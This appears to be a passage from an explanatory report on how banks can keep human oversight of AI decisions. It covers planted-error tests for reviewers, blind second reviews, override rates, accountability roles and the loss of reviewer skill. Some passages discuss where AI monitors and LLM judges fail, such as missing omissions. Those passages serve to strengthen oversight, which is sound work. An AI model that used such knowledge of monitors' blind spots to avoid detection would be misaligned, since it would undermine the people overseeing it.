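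People are not especially good at finding omissions either, but they may not share the models' particular difficulty with them. The physicians who reviewed messages caught omissions at about the same rate as other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* treats this comparison cautiously because the human and machine studies used different tasks and documents. Still, for a loan memo that might leave out a pending lawsuit, a person with a checklist is a more promising second monitor than another model.

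Exception handling also misses errors that look normal, because they never become exceptions. In the food assistance simulation, 21 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors when the AI flagged every error it could detect and people reviewed only flagged cases. That number rose to 27 when people also gave other cases an ordinary review. A bank that relies on triggers or exceptions should therefore have people review a random sample of the remaining decisions, which would also help it estimate how many errors the machine misses.

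**Accountability.** Ghanem distinguishes the person who approves an action from the supervisor who watches the system and the owner who sets policy and accepts the remaining risk. Accountability rests mainly with the owner, and any of the three policies can have one, so the signature that the first policy leaves on each decision is less of an advantage than it seems. JPMorganChase similarly wants each system to have a named owner, and records that let the bank reconstruct who authorised an action and within what limits.

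Ghanem reserves some decisions for people in every case, including changing a system's limits, replacing a model and disabling a control. These decisions are rare and allow time for thought, and one mistake can affect every later case. Citigroup's forgotten 15% threshold and the monitoring rules that TD Bank left switched off for 11 years involved decisions of this kind.

The table applies these criteria to some common actions. It adapts a software security framework, and each firm would have to set its own boundaries.

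| Action | Time for review | Can the firm undo it? | Suitable monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a card for an hour | Seconds | Yes, automatically | A machine, with a person auditing a sample |
| Pay a regular supplier the usual amount | Hours | Sometimes | Fixed rules and a second model, with a person for conflicting records |
| Send a large sum to a new payee | Minutes or hours | Rarely | A person, after the machine's checks |
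| Refuse a consumer loan | Days | Yes, if the applicant appeals in time | A person where the law requires one or facts are missing, and a machine comparing groups |
| Raise a trading limit or switch off an alert | Days | Only for future cases | A person who doesn't run the system |

### Planting errors to test a reviewer

Any policy that relies on people to catch errors needs evidence that they do. Airports have the longest experience of testing people with planted errors. Their software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a forbidden item, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one.

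Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before the score means much. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. If a test has reliability *R*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

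*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

This formula predicted the airport's results well. About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which by the formula takes about 170 images. The test became less useful as scores rose. By the last half-year, most screeners found nearly all the planted images, and it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7.

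A bank would need months to collect this much data on one officer. If it planted files at the airport's rate of 2.9%, an officer who decides 46 files a day would see 100 planted files in about 75 working days. Even then, a score of 60 out of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The bank would have results for a whole team much sooner, and those are enough to show whether the check works.

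Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores predicted real performance by comparing them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those who did better on the planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests, but scores on planted images were higher overall, so a screener who finds 90% of planted items will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. The airport's data also contained no usable false alarm rate, so a bank that copies the method should include some files without errors as controls.

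Planted errors can be too easy to recognise. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that about 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A bank could make the same mistake by planting a salary of €9,999,999. It would do better to reuse errors it has found in its own past files.

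Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Firms can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that they plant errors and revealing each one afterwards, so that reviewers don't blame the machine. According to the airport study, however, a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. People are also better at finding errors when errors are more common, so a score from a month of heavy planting will overstate how well the check works after the planting stops.

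*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring AI monitors and human reviewers together by counting the planted flaws that get past both. This gives the joint miss rate directly, without estimating a correlation. The paper also proposes timing the steps from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the repair. A sudden rise in flags can delay review, and a correct flag is little help if the payment has already gone out by the time someone reads it.

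### Blind judgements and override rates

Planted errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but not whether the machine's answer misled them. To measure that, the firm can have reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's answer, then let them change it. When the reviewer was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share of reviewers who switch directly measures automation bias. Cases where the reviewer was wrong and the machine was right show how often the machine's answer corrected the reviewer.

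Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on a machine when they had to decide before seeing its answer. This procedure takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the whole case, so a firm may be able to use it only for a sample of cases. Reviewers may also enter a token first answer just to see the machine's. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, people's first answers drifted towards the model's bias after many rounds, so recording those answers early does not guarantee that they are independent of the model.

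In a **blind second review**, another person decides the case again without seeing the first reviewer's answer. If the firm then investigates the disagreements, it can also estimate how many errors both people missed. Suppose that each reviewer finds *A* and *B* errors, and that *C* of these are the same. If their misses are unrelated, the total number of errors is about

*A* × *B* / *C*

For example, if two reviewers each find 600 errors and have 360 in common, the estimated total is 1,000. But reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. If there were actually 1,000 errors and the correlation between the reviewers' misses were 0.3, they would have about 432 in common, and the formula would give only 833. Leigh Coney, a consultant whose work American Banker describes, recommends occasional reviews by outside experts, who are less used to the system's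 output. Using outside experts may also lower the correlation, but Coney gives no measurement of the effect.

**Override rates** are the easiest evidence to collect, since most systems already record them, but interpreting them requires knowing the machine's error rate. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and never objects wrongly will override it in 0.6% of cases. Such a reviewer has only a 5% chance of going through 500 cases without an override, so anyone who does deserves a closer look. Fifty cases without an override are too few to draw a conclusion.

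A reviewer with a plausible override rate may still have no skill. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, someone who overrides 5% of its decisions at random has the same override rate as a perfect reviewer. The firm needs planted errors or blind reviews to distinguish the two reviewers, and it needs one or the other anyway to estimate the machine's error rate.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible fault. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a problem. Coney suggests asking reviewers how sure they are and comparing their answers with their accuracy, because high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency.

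### Why reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who passes these tests today may fail them in five years. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice its supervisors depend on. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be inexperienced again, yet will have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is harder than normal.

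Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Banks may be in the same position. A credit officer who assessed loans for ten years before the model arrived can tell when its recommendation makes no sense. Someone hired afterwards may have seen thousands of recommendations but never decided a loan from the accounts alone.

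People who intervene only occasionally also lack a current picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. A trading supervisor who responds to one alert a week has to build that picture while the positions grow. Making supervisors fill in a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

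Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Lending is well suited to both. An officer could decide a few live cases each week without the model, and practise on old files whose outcome the bank knows. The old files provide feedback that daily work rarely does, but only on loans the bank approved. If the model decides the live cases separately, the officer's decisions can also serve as blind judgements. Ghanem suggests checking the effect by regularly measuring how many planted errors each reviewer catches without help.

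Practice can restore a reviewer's ability to analyse accounts, recognise familiar kinds of error and decide without prompting. It can't prepare anyone for a specific failure nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. Practice also won't let a person check a fast system's calculations as they happen, so at most they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

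*Ironies of Automation* gives a reason not to cut training as the machine improves. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. The paper is based on industrial experience and contains no experiment on bankers, so a bank can't use it to estimate how quickly its officers' skills will fade or how many hours of practice they need.
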